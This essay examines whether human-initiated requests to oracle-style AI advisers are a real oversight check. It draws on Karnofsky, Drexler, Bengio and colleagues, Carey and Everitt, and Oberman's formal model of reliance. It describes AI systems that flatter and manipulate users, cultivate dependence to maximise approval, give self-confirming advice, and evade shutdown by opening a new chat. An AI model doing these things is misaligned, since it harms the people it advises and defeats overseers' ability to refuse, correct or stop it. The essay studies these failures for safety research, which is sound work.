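# When influence over the person making a request undermines human initiation as oversight

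## What a request-gated system is and what its check assumes

A request-gated system is an AI system that produces output only when a person requests it and stops once it has answered. Translation pages, route planners and the simplest chat assistants work this way. Many people regard this arrangement as a safeguard because the system does nothing until a person decides to make a request. But the system's earlier answers may have partly shaped that person's reasons for asking and for following its suggestions, in which case it is not obvious how much the person's decision checks the system.

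That person is the requester, who decides whether to call the system, what to ask it and what to do with the answer. For example, a saver might ask a chat adviser each month what to do with her pension. She could instead have given a program standing authority over the account. Once she switched it on, the program would track prices and move her money between funds whenever its calculations favoured a move, without any further decision from her. The chat adviser might run the same calculations, but it gives her the results as text only after she asks, and the money stays where it is until she moves it.

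Gating restricts when a system works, but not what it can do once someone has called it. A coding assistant that runs only on instruction may still delete the wrong folder. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses the narrower term "oracle" for an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. The chat adviser is an oracle, but the coding assistant is not. Most of the argument about requesters concerns oracles, because an oracle can change the world only through a reader.

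The boundary of "request-gated" is slightly unclear. A user can ask once for a summary every Monday and receive fifty-two a year. An app can remind a user to review their pension, in which case the user still opens the conversation, but at the app's prompting. A single instruction can start hours of work involving hundreds of steps. The safeguard should be strongest in the clearest case, where the system answers one question and then does nothing until the next.

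Proposals to build question-answering systems instead of agents were widely discussed around 2012. That year, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an AI-risk research charity, argued that advanced AI could work as a tool like Google Maps, which displays a route for the user to "consider, use and export or discard". From the start, people worried that such a system could still affect the world, because a person reads its answers and acts on them. Oberman says in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) that a persuasive oracle therefore "has an actuator after all" (an actuator is the part of a machine that moves things).

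### Four powers

The initiation check is the oversight people expect from requiring a person to make a request before the system acts. It consists of four powers held by the requester, which guard against different failures.

Requiring a person to start the system guards against activity that nobody asked for. A program that runs continuously can act when no one is watching, or carry on with a task after the reason for it has gone. In a month when the saver does not ask, the adviser does nothing to her pension.

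The power to direct lets the requester pick the problem. It is meant to prevent competent work on the wrong thing, such as when a system drifts from its narrow assigned job into a neighbouring one. If the requester asks the adviser about fund charges, it works on those and does not go on to reorganise her mortgage.

The power to disregard an answer applies after the system has given it, and it lets the user keep a bad answer from causing harm. Karnofsky illustrates this power with Google Maps, in which a user who dislikes a route changes some settings and considers another. It can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw when framing the question. In an oracle, it matters more than the other three powers because it is the last check before the answer affects the world.

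Finally, the power to stop limits how long a fault can continue once someone has noticed it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example of this power failing, in which a chatbot receives an instruction to shut down and opens a new chat window to continue the conversation. A request-gated system that works as advertised does not do this, because each answer ends by itself. The requester still has to decide whether to come back, so stopping a series of conversations mostly means not starting another one.

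European law contains a similar list. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provision covers only high-risk systems, and requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something equivalent. These match the powers to start, disregard and stop, but the power to choose the question has no clear counterpart. The same paragraph also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much, so the drafters did not think these powers were enough. But they describe over-reliance as a tendency to be aware of, and leave open whether the outputs themselves might increase it.

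### The independence condition

All four powers assume that the system being checked did not produce the wants and judgments the requester uses to check it. We can call this the independence condition. A company that requires two signatures on large payments gains nothing if the second signatory signs whatever the first gives her. Both signatures are genuine and the procedure was followed, but only one person has looked at the payment. Likewise, if a requester's wish to ask or to follow came from the system, she still presses the button, but doing so no longer adds an outside judgment.

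The check can weaken while the procedure stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten of an adviser's hundred answers contain a serious mistake, and that the saver would catch six of them if she thought for herself. If she follows a random half of the answers without thinking, she will catch about three. If she follows all of them without thinking, she will catch none, and all ten mistakes will affect her pension just as they would if the program had authority over the account. She is equally free to refuse in each case, but her reliance changes. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, which Oberman writes as $\varepsilon$. He likewise describes the system as a boxed oracle at $\varepsilon = 0$ and as an agent that acts through the human at $\varepsilon = 1$.

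The condition can fail separately for each power. Carey and Everitt's running example illustrates how it can fail for the power to start. In the example, developers have trained a future, very capable chatbot to maximise the time a person spends with it. The user may open every conversation, but if earlier conversations gave her the appetite for the next one, the number of conversations follows from what the developers trained for and has little to do with her own need for advice. She then lets in work that she has no reason of her own to want, which the gate was meant to keep out.

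The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that an oracle's responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. If training rewards correct answers, a reply that leads the user towards an easier next question raises the score just as a better answer to a hard question does. The user still types each question herself, but the earlier replies have narrowed the questions she thinks to ask, so she has less power to direct the system.

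A person can lose the ability to disregard an assistant's advice without being tricked. Oberman describes a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions and, because they are usually right, stops checking them. A year later he follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. His goals have not changed and he is still free to ignore the directions, but he has lost the habit of overruling them and the knowledge he would need to do so. Oberman's general point is that freedom to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, while safety has to hold over a whole relationship. The independence condition can therefore fail because the assistant does its job well.

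For the power to stop, Carey and Everitt have made the assumption exact. A user controls the chatbot, on their account, only if it fully follows her instructions and also does not inappropriately influence her decision to disengage. Write $H=0$ for a request to shut down, $S=0$ for the system's actually shutting down, and $U$ for how well things go for the human. The first requirement, obedience, is

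$$P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1,$$

where "do" means that one imagines setting the request by hand, whatever would otherwise have led up to it. If a request comes, for any reason at all, shutdown follows with certainty. The second requirement is about the person. She is vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what she can observe}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{what she can observe}] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0,$$

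which in words means that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she should expect to do better with the system off. She may ask more often than that, but not less.

A system can satisfy the first formula while ensuring that the request never comes. Testing the stop button would not reveal this, because the button works whenever someone presses it. Carey and Everitt's definition therefore also requires that the system's behaviour leave the person vigilant. Their third requirement, caution, is that shutting the system down must not itself leave the person worse off than some neutral level. Without it, a system could make itself indispensable, so that even a person with clear judgment would have good reason not to stop it. The saver would be in that position if the only usable record of her pension were in the adviser's chat history. Such dependence is a different defect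 from a failure of independence, because it worsens her situation without impairing her judgment.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three requirements does the person no harm in expectation. But they point out that such a system could still influence her mood, her preferences or the instructions she gives about other things, as long as it did enough other good to leave her better off on balance. Their proof about the power to stop the system therefore does not extend to the other three powers.

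*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that a person supervising an AI system must meet to reduce its risks. She needs causal power, so that her intervention makes a real difference; epistemic access, so that she knows enough about the situation and what would help; self-control, so that she can decide on a course of action and carry it through; and fitting intentions, so that she wants to reduce the risk. A working button supplies only causal power. The independence condition bears on the other three, because a one-sided choice of facts damages what she knows, habitual deference damages her ability to decide otherwise, and a change in what she wants damages her intentions. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the same four conditions, describes an overseer whom another person threatens and whose actions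 are then "steered by another agent". For request-gated systems, the question is whether the system under oversight can do the steering, without any threat and while the overseer is content.

A requester need not be free of the system's influence. People ask questions in order to be influenced by the answers. If the saver learns from her adviser that one of her funds charges 1.5 per cent a year and moves her money because of it, the adviser has done its job. An independence condition that ruled this out would rule out every useful adviser. The condition requires that her capacity to weigh the answer come from somewhere other than the adviser. This capacity includes noticing that an answer is thin, comparing it with another source and rejecting it. Her views about money can come from her parents, newspapers or salesmen, because she is not checking any of them. Independence is also a matter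 of degree, and it may hold for one capacity and fail for another. For example, a person may have fallen into asking far too often and still judge each answer coolly.

### Three advisers

The saver is near retirement and has two defensible options. She can buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life, or keep the money invested and draw on it as she needs it. Each month she asks a chat adviser what to do. She always starts the conversation and can end it at any time, and no adviser can make changes to the account.

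Adviser A explains what each option costs, what could go wrong with it, and which facts about her health, other income and tolerance for losses would favour one or the other.

Adviser B tells her nothing false, and if she asks about staying invested, it answers correctly. But it ends every reply by arguing for the annuity, in whatever way best fits what she has just told it.

Adviser C flatters her by praising her good sense, most warmly when she has taken its advice. It selects true facts about pensions that make the subject look too complicated to handle alone. It often ends its replies with something to revisit next month. Over the year she comes to defer to it, and she keeps coming back.

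## The case that the request remains a real check

Even with adviser C, only the saver can move her money. She can leave the chat closed for a year, show its answers to a friend, or read them all and buy nothing. People who trust request-gated systems start from facts like these and argue that nothing happens unless someone asks, that a person has time to think before she acts on an answer, that people have always taken advice and still made their own decisions, and that a system with no aim of its own has no reason to steer anyone.

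### Nothing happens while nobody asks

In Karnofsky's proposal, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool gives the user a summary of the best action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all software of the time allowed this. For example, Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show Jeopardy!, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

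Karnofsky applies the same rule where one might expect a tool to start acting by itself. A program may need more data to score its options, and collecting data is also an action. His tool would report what data it suggests collecting and why, and a person would decide whether to collect it. Even a tool that people used to improve its own code would stop after a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool.

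*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a question-answering system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain a set of observations, and its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. The system would keep no record of its interactions with the world from one query to the next, so it would have no project to resume.

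This protects the powers to start and to stop, and it is probably the strongest part of the case because it holds whatever advice the system gives. An engineer can confirm it by inspecting the program, without judging any advice. It also prevents the system from choosing when to contact the saver. If share prices fell by a fifth overnight, a program that could send messages might reach her while she was frightened, whereas a gated adviser reaches her only if she opens the chat.

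However, gating rules out only what the system does by itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers, and feeds the results back in. Every step would still begin with a request, but no person would make it. Readers of Karnofsky's proposal had raised a similar worry in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). One noted that whoever has the technology for a general tool also has the technology for a general agent, and another expected people to hand over more and more for the sake of speed. Karnofsky thought that a programmer who launches an agent to gain power is ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy is security against such people. That may be right, but the argument then assumes that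 a person makes each request for her own reasons.

### Time between answer and act

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, each performing a bounded task. These services could produce agents, among many other things, but progress in AI would not depend on agents. Drexler then asks whether competition would force people to hand over their decisions to such systems anyway.

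Drexler's answer depends on how fast the decision has to be. In missile guidance or financial trading, whoever pauses to think loses, so people will hand over control. A long-term strategy takes effect over months or years, so leaders can spend a few days thinking with little loss. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, so leaders gain little by giving up the choice among them. Drexler adds that people can decide in advance how to respond to emergencies. US nuclear strategy, for example, provides for a very fast counterstrike, and planners have revised it over decades.

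The saver's decision is slow in this sense, because nothing forces her to buy an annuity on the evening she reads about it. She can wait a month or ask someone else. The delay protects her power to disregard the answer. It also gives her some power to direct, because she can come back with a different question.

Karnofsky also values the delay because he thinks complex plans usually fail without feedback. He imagined designers releasing an all-powerful agent whose values they believed they had proved safe, after a hundred experts had checked the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. With a tool, people could examine the reasoning and run experiments before relying on it. Bengio and colleagues similarly plan to let a reader ask Scientist AI to justify any step of an explanation and then question the justification, much as scientists do in peer review.

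But time helps only a person who uses it and has something to compare the answer with. Drexler allows that a decision maker in a hurry might scan the options and make a "quick, gut choice", in which case whatever drew up the list has made most of the decision. If an adviser shows the saver three annuities out of two hundred, she can choose freely among the three, but the adviser has already ruled out the other 197.

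Drexler suggests judging the options on such lists by Pareto criteria, under which an option drops out if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This would remove a bad annuity that was listed only to make another option look attractive. It would rarely cut two hundred options to three, because a product that costs more usually offers something more, and the criterion does not settle how to pick the three. Asking the adviser to justify its selection may expose a mistake, but it gives her more of the same system's output to judge. So the argument assumes that the requester is willing to doubt the answer and can check it against another source.

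### The comparison with human advisers

A patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends usually remains in control of her life. She could not have worked out the dose herself, but she chose to see a doctor and could have refused the treatment. A traveller who uses a map or a gardener who consults a book usually remains in control too. If a chat assistant is a similar kind of adviser, the person making the request keeps all four powers, most importantly the power to disregard its advice.

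In *AI is not an agent*, an Oxford Internet Institute essay, Margaryan (2025) gives this idea a philosophical basis, which she calls the human-at-the-helm thesis. She is responding to Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and could take power away from people. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which current machines cannot do. She concludes that the person is the only agent in the exchange and uses the machine to pursue their own goals. Margaryan also rejects the milder idea that people and AI collaborate, because collaborators need a similar capacity for intention and responsibility.

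This seems a good argument about who is responsible, but it does less to show that the requester is free of the system's influence. A slot machine has no forethought, yet it can keep people playing long after they meant to leave. Margaryan assumes that the guiding goals are the person's own, which is the independence condition. Formally dividing the roles does not guarantee that independence either. She recalls that in 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work. Even then, he admitted that people might stay in the loop more to serve the machines than to be served by them.

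The everyday comparison with doctors and maps is stronger than the philosophical thesis. It shows that it is normal to act on advice one cannot fully check. People also use advice without obeying it. Oberman, who criticizes the "free to ignore it" view, says his own model leaves this out. His example is a driver who sees the recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead, and takes a different route. She uses the recommendation as evidence in making her own plan. An estimate of an adviser's influence that counts only people who obey or ignore the advice will miss people like her.

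Still, the familiar advisers come with protections that a chat adviser may lack. A book gives every reader the same text, so one careful reviewer can warn them all. A paper map does not change based on what its owner did yesterday. A doctor adapts to the patient, but she answers to a regulator, and the patient can get a second opinion. Adviser B tailors its case for the annuity to what the saver has just told it, and nobody else sees that version.

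Human advice is also less benign than the comparison with doctors suggests. Drexler notes that people often give advice to get the client to do what suits the adviser. Bengio and colleagues note that many people have done something under the "spell" of a persuasive person and later regretted it. They liken superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. The comparison therefore holds only if the defences the requester developed against other people work about as well against the system.

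### Advice from a system with no aim

If the system never steers, the requester's defences matter much less. Karnofsky argues that Google Maps may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that he has no reason to expect it to deliberately "trick" him, because it isn't maximizing anything that depends on his taking the route. For the same reason, he distinguishes his tool, which has no goals of its own and so doesn't need to be confined, from the oracle as others then discussed it, which was an agent with its own goals that people hoped to control by locking it in a box.

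If this argument holds, it would cover the powers that gating and delay leave exposed, namely the requester's ability to think of the right questions and to judge the replies. It would also require the least of her, because the burden would move to whoever builds the system. Even a credulous requester in a hurry would be safe from deliberate steering, though not from honest mistakes or her own laziness.

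Drexler shows how a builder might meet it. Let $m$ be a message that recommends an action $a$, let $p(m)$ be the probability that the client follows it, and let $V(a)$ and $V_0$ be the value of what happens if she does and if she does not. An adviser built to produce good results would maximise

$$p(m)\,V(a) + \bigl(1-p(m)\bigr)\,V_0 .$$

Suppose the annuity is worth 100 to the saver and doing nothing is worth 60. A fair description that persuades her half the time scores 80, and a frightening one that persuades her nine times in ten scores 96. The adviser therefore does better by frightening her, even though the annuity is good for her. Drexler proposes scoring the result conditional on her accepting the advice, which leaves only $V(a)$. Both descriptions then score 100, so the adviser gains nothing by making her more likely to accept.

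The tie removes the reward for manipulation but does not penalise it. If the system has picked up alarming language from its training text, this score will not correct that. The calculation also assumes that the value of the outcome depends only on the action. If the builders measured value by the saver's reported satisfaction, flattery could raise the score without changing what she did.

A commenter in the 2012 thread noticed a related gap in Karnofsky's two-step design, which doesn't specify what the prediction step should forecast. It could predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program displayed that action to them. The second forecast includes the display's effect on the reader, so a program that used it would rank its options partly by how persuasive they were.

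Bengio and colleagues propose using training to remove the aim of influencing the reader. They hold that dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to state probabilities. Its training objective would have a single best solution, so each question would have one correct probability, given the system's theories and data, and the system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. The training would also use a fixed body of data with no feedback from what people did with the answers, so it could not reward influence over them.

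The guarantee of a single answer holds only for a system that has reached the optimum. A real network would only approximate that optimum, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as an important part of their research plan. When they wrote, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems with short theories.

Bengio and colleagues' definition of a goal also limits how far this argument can reassure people about ordinary assistants. Under that definition, a language model that has learned only to predict human text has no goals. They say it typically gains some through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual ways of turning such a model into an assistant. The saver's chat adviser was probably trained in this way. They also warn that some of the risks of goal-seeking could return if users ask even Scientist AI for plans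 of action, and a question about what to do with a pension is a request for a plan.

### What the defenders concede about persuasive answers

Karnofsky concedes the least. In his 2012 argument the tool can be wrong, but he does not consider an answer that persuades too well.

Drexler concedes that developers can choose whether to use his conditional scoring, and he expects competition to put those who use it at a disadvantage. When developers' success depends on demand for their systems' outputs, he thinks the most popular systems may "optimize advice for seduction rather than value". He expects the most appealing advice to be harmful in many cases, just as the news stories that draw the most attention are often false. Without effective counter-pressure, he expects competition often to favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices. He does not think human oversight would be enough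 either, because a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them. By this reasoning, adviser A could lose its customers to adviser C even though every customer chose freely.

Margaryan ends her essay by warning that people must be vigilant about becoming too dependent on AI tools and the logic they encode, which may diminish people's autonomy and exploit their attention. This warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a human is securely in control, because the person who must be vigilant is the same person whose autonomy the tools may be diminishing.

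Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle's answers affect the world through its users, and that one may therefore view it as an agent that acts indirectly. This would be dangerous if the system had goals in the world. For example, a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable, a possibility that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also lists. Bengio and colleagues add that even a system with no such goal can change an event by predicting it, and that people could use Scientist AI to write tailored propaganda.

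Their main remedy does not rely on the reader's freedom to refuse. They would have another copy of the system estimate the probability that an answer will cause harm, and withhold the answer if the estimate is too high. They say laws and treaties would also be necessary. Oberman, one of their co-authors, has since gone further in a 2026 paper that lists an affiliation with LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. He denies that the freedom to ignore a system's advice is enough to make it safe.

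## The case that influence over the requester defeats the check

The defenders' arguments all depend on the requester at the last step, because an answer is only text until she acts on it. Critics argue that this dependence is what allows influence over her to defeat the check. If a system's answers affect the world only through her, a system that can reliably change what she does can act through her, even if it controls no machinery and doesn't have the password to her account.

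### The reader as the system's means of acting

*Thinking inside the box* found considerable challenges even in oracles. Much of the early discussion of such systems was about whether people could keep them confined or would be talked into releasing them. The worry about the requester applies even if the system never escapes, because its answers can still do harm if people carry them out.

Critics of Karnofsky's tool pressed this worry in 2012 by asking how anyone would program it. The problem lies in the seemingly harmless last step of his sketch, reporting the best action to the user. On a hard problem, the report cannot contain the whole calculation. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, chose its moves by searching billions of possible continuations, far more than a player who asked why a pawn should advance could read. If a program recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting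 protein will cure a cancer, a biologist may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Somebody therefore has to write a rule for choosing what the program displays. For the explanation to be useful, that rule has to refer to what the reader will understand, believe or do.

The critics thought the obvious rules would go wrong. One such rule has the program pick whichever report will prove most accurate once the reader has seen it. In an example from that discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the forecast correct and also meets his request, because the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction is self-confirming, meaning that it comes true because someone heard it and acted on it.

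Even if a program only displays text, and only when someone asks, a rule that scores the eventual outcome will favour a false explanation whenever the truth would lead the reader to do something worse. If the score is how happy the reader ends up, the highest-scoring advice may be whatever persuades him to take drugs.

These thought experiments are about programs that choose explanations by their predicted effect on a reader. They show that knowing a program only makes suggestions is not enough to establish that it is safe, because its safety also depends on how it selects them. They leave open whether every oracle steers its reader, since Drexler's conditional scoring and Bengio and colleagues' fixed training data are attempts to build advisers that do not choose this way. The critics had no precise account of how much safety a person's approval adds.

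### A check that wears away and a check that was never there

The objection has a weak and a strong version, and people often shift between them. In the weak version, the requester can check the system at first but loses some of that power as she uses the system. In the strong version, she never had that power, because a system that can predict her response to every possible message can choose her action by choosing which message to send. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess master can make any legal move but still loses, because the master has an answer to each one.

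The strong version of this case, that influence makes a person's ability to refuse worthless as a check, requires almost complete control over her choices. Suppose an adviser can describe an annuity in many ways, and a saver would buy it 70 per cent of the time after the most persuasive description and 30 per cent of the time after the least. The adviser's choice of description can then change her chance of buying by 40 percentage points. That is a lot of influence, but she still refuses 30 per cent of the time after the most persuasive description. For her ability to refuse to provide no check, a system in the adviser's place would need a description that worked almost every time, and it would need one for nearly any action it might favour. It would have to predict that particular person very closely, and nobody else's advice could interfere.

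The weak version requires only that reliance grow faster than it fades, so it could be true of an ordinary route planner. A user who rejects a carefully tailored argument in her first week is a counterexample to the strong version, but her refusal is little evidence about the weak one, which concerns what she will do in her fiftieth week.

### Reliance as something the answers change

Earlier work had studied how trust in machines grows with use. Oberman models the weak version mathematically and asks whether a restriction fixed before launch still guarantees anything once that trust has begun to grow.

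Let $x_t$ be the person's situation in round $t$, such as the state of the saver's pension this month. Left alone, she acts in her usual way, which leads to the next situation with probabilities $T_0$. If she does what a message $m_t$ tells her, the probabilities are $D$ instead. Her behaviour is a mixture of the two:

$$\Pr(x_{t+1}) = \varepsilon_t\, D(m_t) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\, T_0.$$

At $\varepsilon_t = 0.3$, she follows the message three times in ten and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. A message can therefore change the probability of anything she does in that round by at most 30 percentage points. So $\varepsilon$ is both how often she complies and the upper limit on how much a single message can change the probability of any action. In the strong version of the objection, $\varepsilon = 1$.

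Many formal treatments would fix $\varepsilon$ as a property of the person or the interface. In this model it changes from round to round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the latest message builds it up. Messages that flatter her or make her feel dependent have a high $\eta$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon_t)$ means that each message affects only the part of her behaviour that is still independent, so reliance grows more slowly as that part shrinks. If every message has the same strength $\eta$, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. For example, if $\eta$ is 10 per cent and $\delta$ is 5 per cent, it settles at two thirds. Reliance approaches 1 only if very little of it fades each round.

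Oberman calls the second equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out the quality of the advice, so a person in the model does not grow more cautious after a bad month. Oberman omits it because he wants a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is. The equation is therefore not meant to describe the psychology of trust.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

To say that the requester loses control, one needs a measure of control. Oberman takes what a person can secure for herself whatever the system tells her. For any goal $u$ she might have, he defines

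$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi$ is her plan for acting, $\sigma$ is a rule for choosing the system's messages, and $V$ is the total value she gets, with later rounds counting for less. She picks the plan that does best against the worst possible messages. Her power is the whole collection of these guaranteed values, one for each goal, and nobody has to say which goals are likely.

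In the smallest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy alternative she values at 0. On her own, she always chooses the hard task. If the worst messages all point to the easy alternative, she follows them a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, so she can guarantee herself $1-\varepsilon$ a round.

Taking the minimum over messages may seem unfair to a good adviser. Suppose the system always recommends what the person would have done anyway. She does the hard task every round and loses nothing, but her guarantee is still $1-\varepsilon$. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". If the messages changed, perhaps because the company retrained the system, she would follow the new ones just as often.

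He takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as non-domination in *Republicanism* (1997). On that view, a person is unfree if someone else has the capacity to interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never use it. For example, a servant with a gentle master is unfree because, even if nobody interferes with him today, he depends on the master's good mood continuing.

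Read this way, the measure accounts for restraints on power, which the defenders' comparison with doctors leaves out. A patient may follow her doctor's advice nine times in ten and do very well, but a doctor who can lose her licence is not free to recommend whatever she likes, so her power over the patient is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense. Oberman takes the minimum over every message in the system's repertoire, so a restraint counts only if it removes messages from that repertoire. His measure will therefore overstate the domination wherever real restraints make the worst messages unlikely but do not rule them out. It is suited to certifying a system whose future behaviour nobody can vouch for, but it is too harsh as a description of how a typical user is faring. For this reason, Oberman credits the system separately for the good it does when he adds up a person's total loss.

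His first result is that higher reliance never raises the guarantee, for any goal. The proof shows that a system can reproduce the effect it would have on a less reliant person. For example, if a person has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the system could send the worst messages from the $\varepsilon = 0.2$ case in 40 per cent of rounds and otherwise recommend whatever she was about to do. She would then follow a bad message in 20 per cent of rounds ($0.5 \times 0.4$) and act as she would have alone in the other 80 per cent, exactly as she would at 0.2. Any harm possible at 0.2 is therefore possible at 0.5, and greater harm may be possible too.

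The argument works only if the system can recommend anything the requester might do on her own, including carrying on as usual. Suppose training rewards the system when she does A, but its only available message is "do B". More reliance on the system can then work against what training rewards, because she does B whenever she obeys. The condition seems reasonable for a chat assistant, which can write almost any text.

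A second result favours the defenders. The person's loss from weakened control is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is her reliance and $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round relative to this one. She therefore loses nothing if she has no reliance, and little if her reliance is very low. Oberman concludes that influence "has to be bought" before control can be lost, which contradicts the strong version as a claim about the first conversation. But the bound rises quickly with reliance. At $\gamma = 0.9$, when the most she could ever gain is 10, a reliance of 5 per cent already allows a loss of up to 5.

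### When it pays to build reliance

So far nothing explains why a system would send messages that build reliance. Oberman supplies a motive by supposing that the system maximises the user's approval, added up over the whole relationship. In each round it can send one of two messages. An answer is as helpful as possible and does not affect reliance. Cultivation builds reliance at strength $\eta$ but is slightly less useful, so it earns $c$ less approval that day. The approval for a message $m$ is

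$$r(m,\varepsilon) = q(m) + \alpha\,\varepsilon,$$

where $q(m)$ is what the content earns and $\alpha\varepsilon$ is a bonus from reliance itself. The reason for the bonus is that a user who already defers to an adviser second-guesses it less, and so rates the same answer more highly.

Cultivation is then an investment. It costs $c$ now and raises approval in every later round. Whether it pays depends on $\gamma$, which one can think of as patience or as the length of relationship that the training takes into account. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 gives weight to roughly the next 20 rounds, and 0.99 to roughly the next 100. Building reliance pays only above the threshold

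$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)},$$

and it stops paying once reliance reaches

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{c\,\bigl(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\bigr)}{\alpha\eta\gamma}.$$

If reliance doesn't fade ($\delta = 0$), the highest-scoring policy cultivates it only at the start, because reliance gained early earns the bonus for longer. After that, the policy gives helpful answers forever. Someone who examined only the later conversations would find nothing wrong with them.

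Oberman's main example uses $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, so the threshold for $\gamma$ is $0.1/0.11$, or about 0.909. A single cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. The present value of those additions is 0.09 at $\gamma = 0.90$, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.95$, which is enough to make the message worth sending.

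As reliance grows, each cultivating message adds less to it, and cultivation stops once reliance reaches $\hat\varepsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $\hat\varepsilon$ is $1 - 0.005/0.0095$, or about 0.474. Starting from zero, reliance after $k$ cultivating messages is $1 - 0.99^k$, which reaches 0.474 when $k$ is about 63.9, so cultivation stops after 64 rounds. (Oberman gives the threshold of 0.909. The 0.474, the 64 rounds and the table below come from a recalculation with his formulas.) Those 64 rounds would take over five years for a saver who asks once a month, and about two months for someone who talks to an assistant every day.

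| Patience $\gamma$ | Rounds that carry weight, roughly | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance at which it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0 | never starts |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 14 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 0.90 |

Every row has the same approval weights, the same user and the same two messages. Only the horizon differs, and lengthening it changes the result from a system that never cultivates to one whose user follows it nine times in ten. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, so does the final level of reliance. The weak version of the objection therefore becomes the strong one only in the limit of a very long relationship in which reliance never fades. Oberman concludes that tests of a model's disposition are not enough, because memory and the length of the relationship matter just as much.

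In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction, impatience makes addiction more likely because the addict does the planning and gives too little weight to later harm. In Oberman's model the supplier does the planning, so the supplier's patience makes dependence more likely. The nearest commercial parallel is a firm that charges little at first to win customers who will find it costly to leave.

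The calculation describes the policy with the highest total approval. Whether training on approval produces anything like that policy is an empirical question. If a company trained its assistant on ratings of single replies, with no credit for later conversations, $\gamma$ would be near zero across conversations, and the mathematical model would predict no deliberate build-up.

### Why a limit checked once bounds nothing

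Suppose an inspector checks an oracle only once, before launch. She approves it after confirming that people currently follow it no more than, say, 10 per cent of the time, and that no message can move behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Oberman calls this arrangement static boxing and proves that it guarantees almost nothing.

Every message complies with the rule about messages, because if a person follows advice a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, no message can change her behaviour by more than $\varepsilon$. After 64 rounds of cultivation, a message that moves her by 47 points complies just as fully as one that moved her by a single point near the start. The figure that the inspector measured has changed by then, but the arrangement doesn't require anyone to measure it again.

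Oberman also shows that a lower initial reliance would not help. Suppose the inspector certifies any initial reliance below 1 and promises that the user will never lose more than a share $b$ of the value the user could secure alone. However close $b$ is to 1, a long enough relationship will break that promise. For example, the inspector might find zero reliance and promise a loss below 80 per cent, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss in the two-action example reaches 90 per cent (last row of the table).

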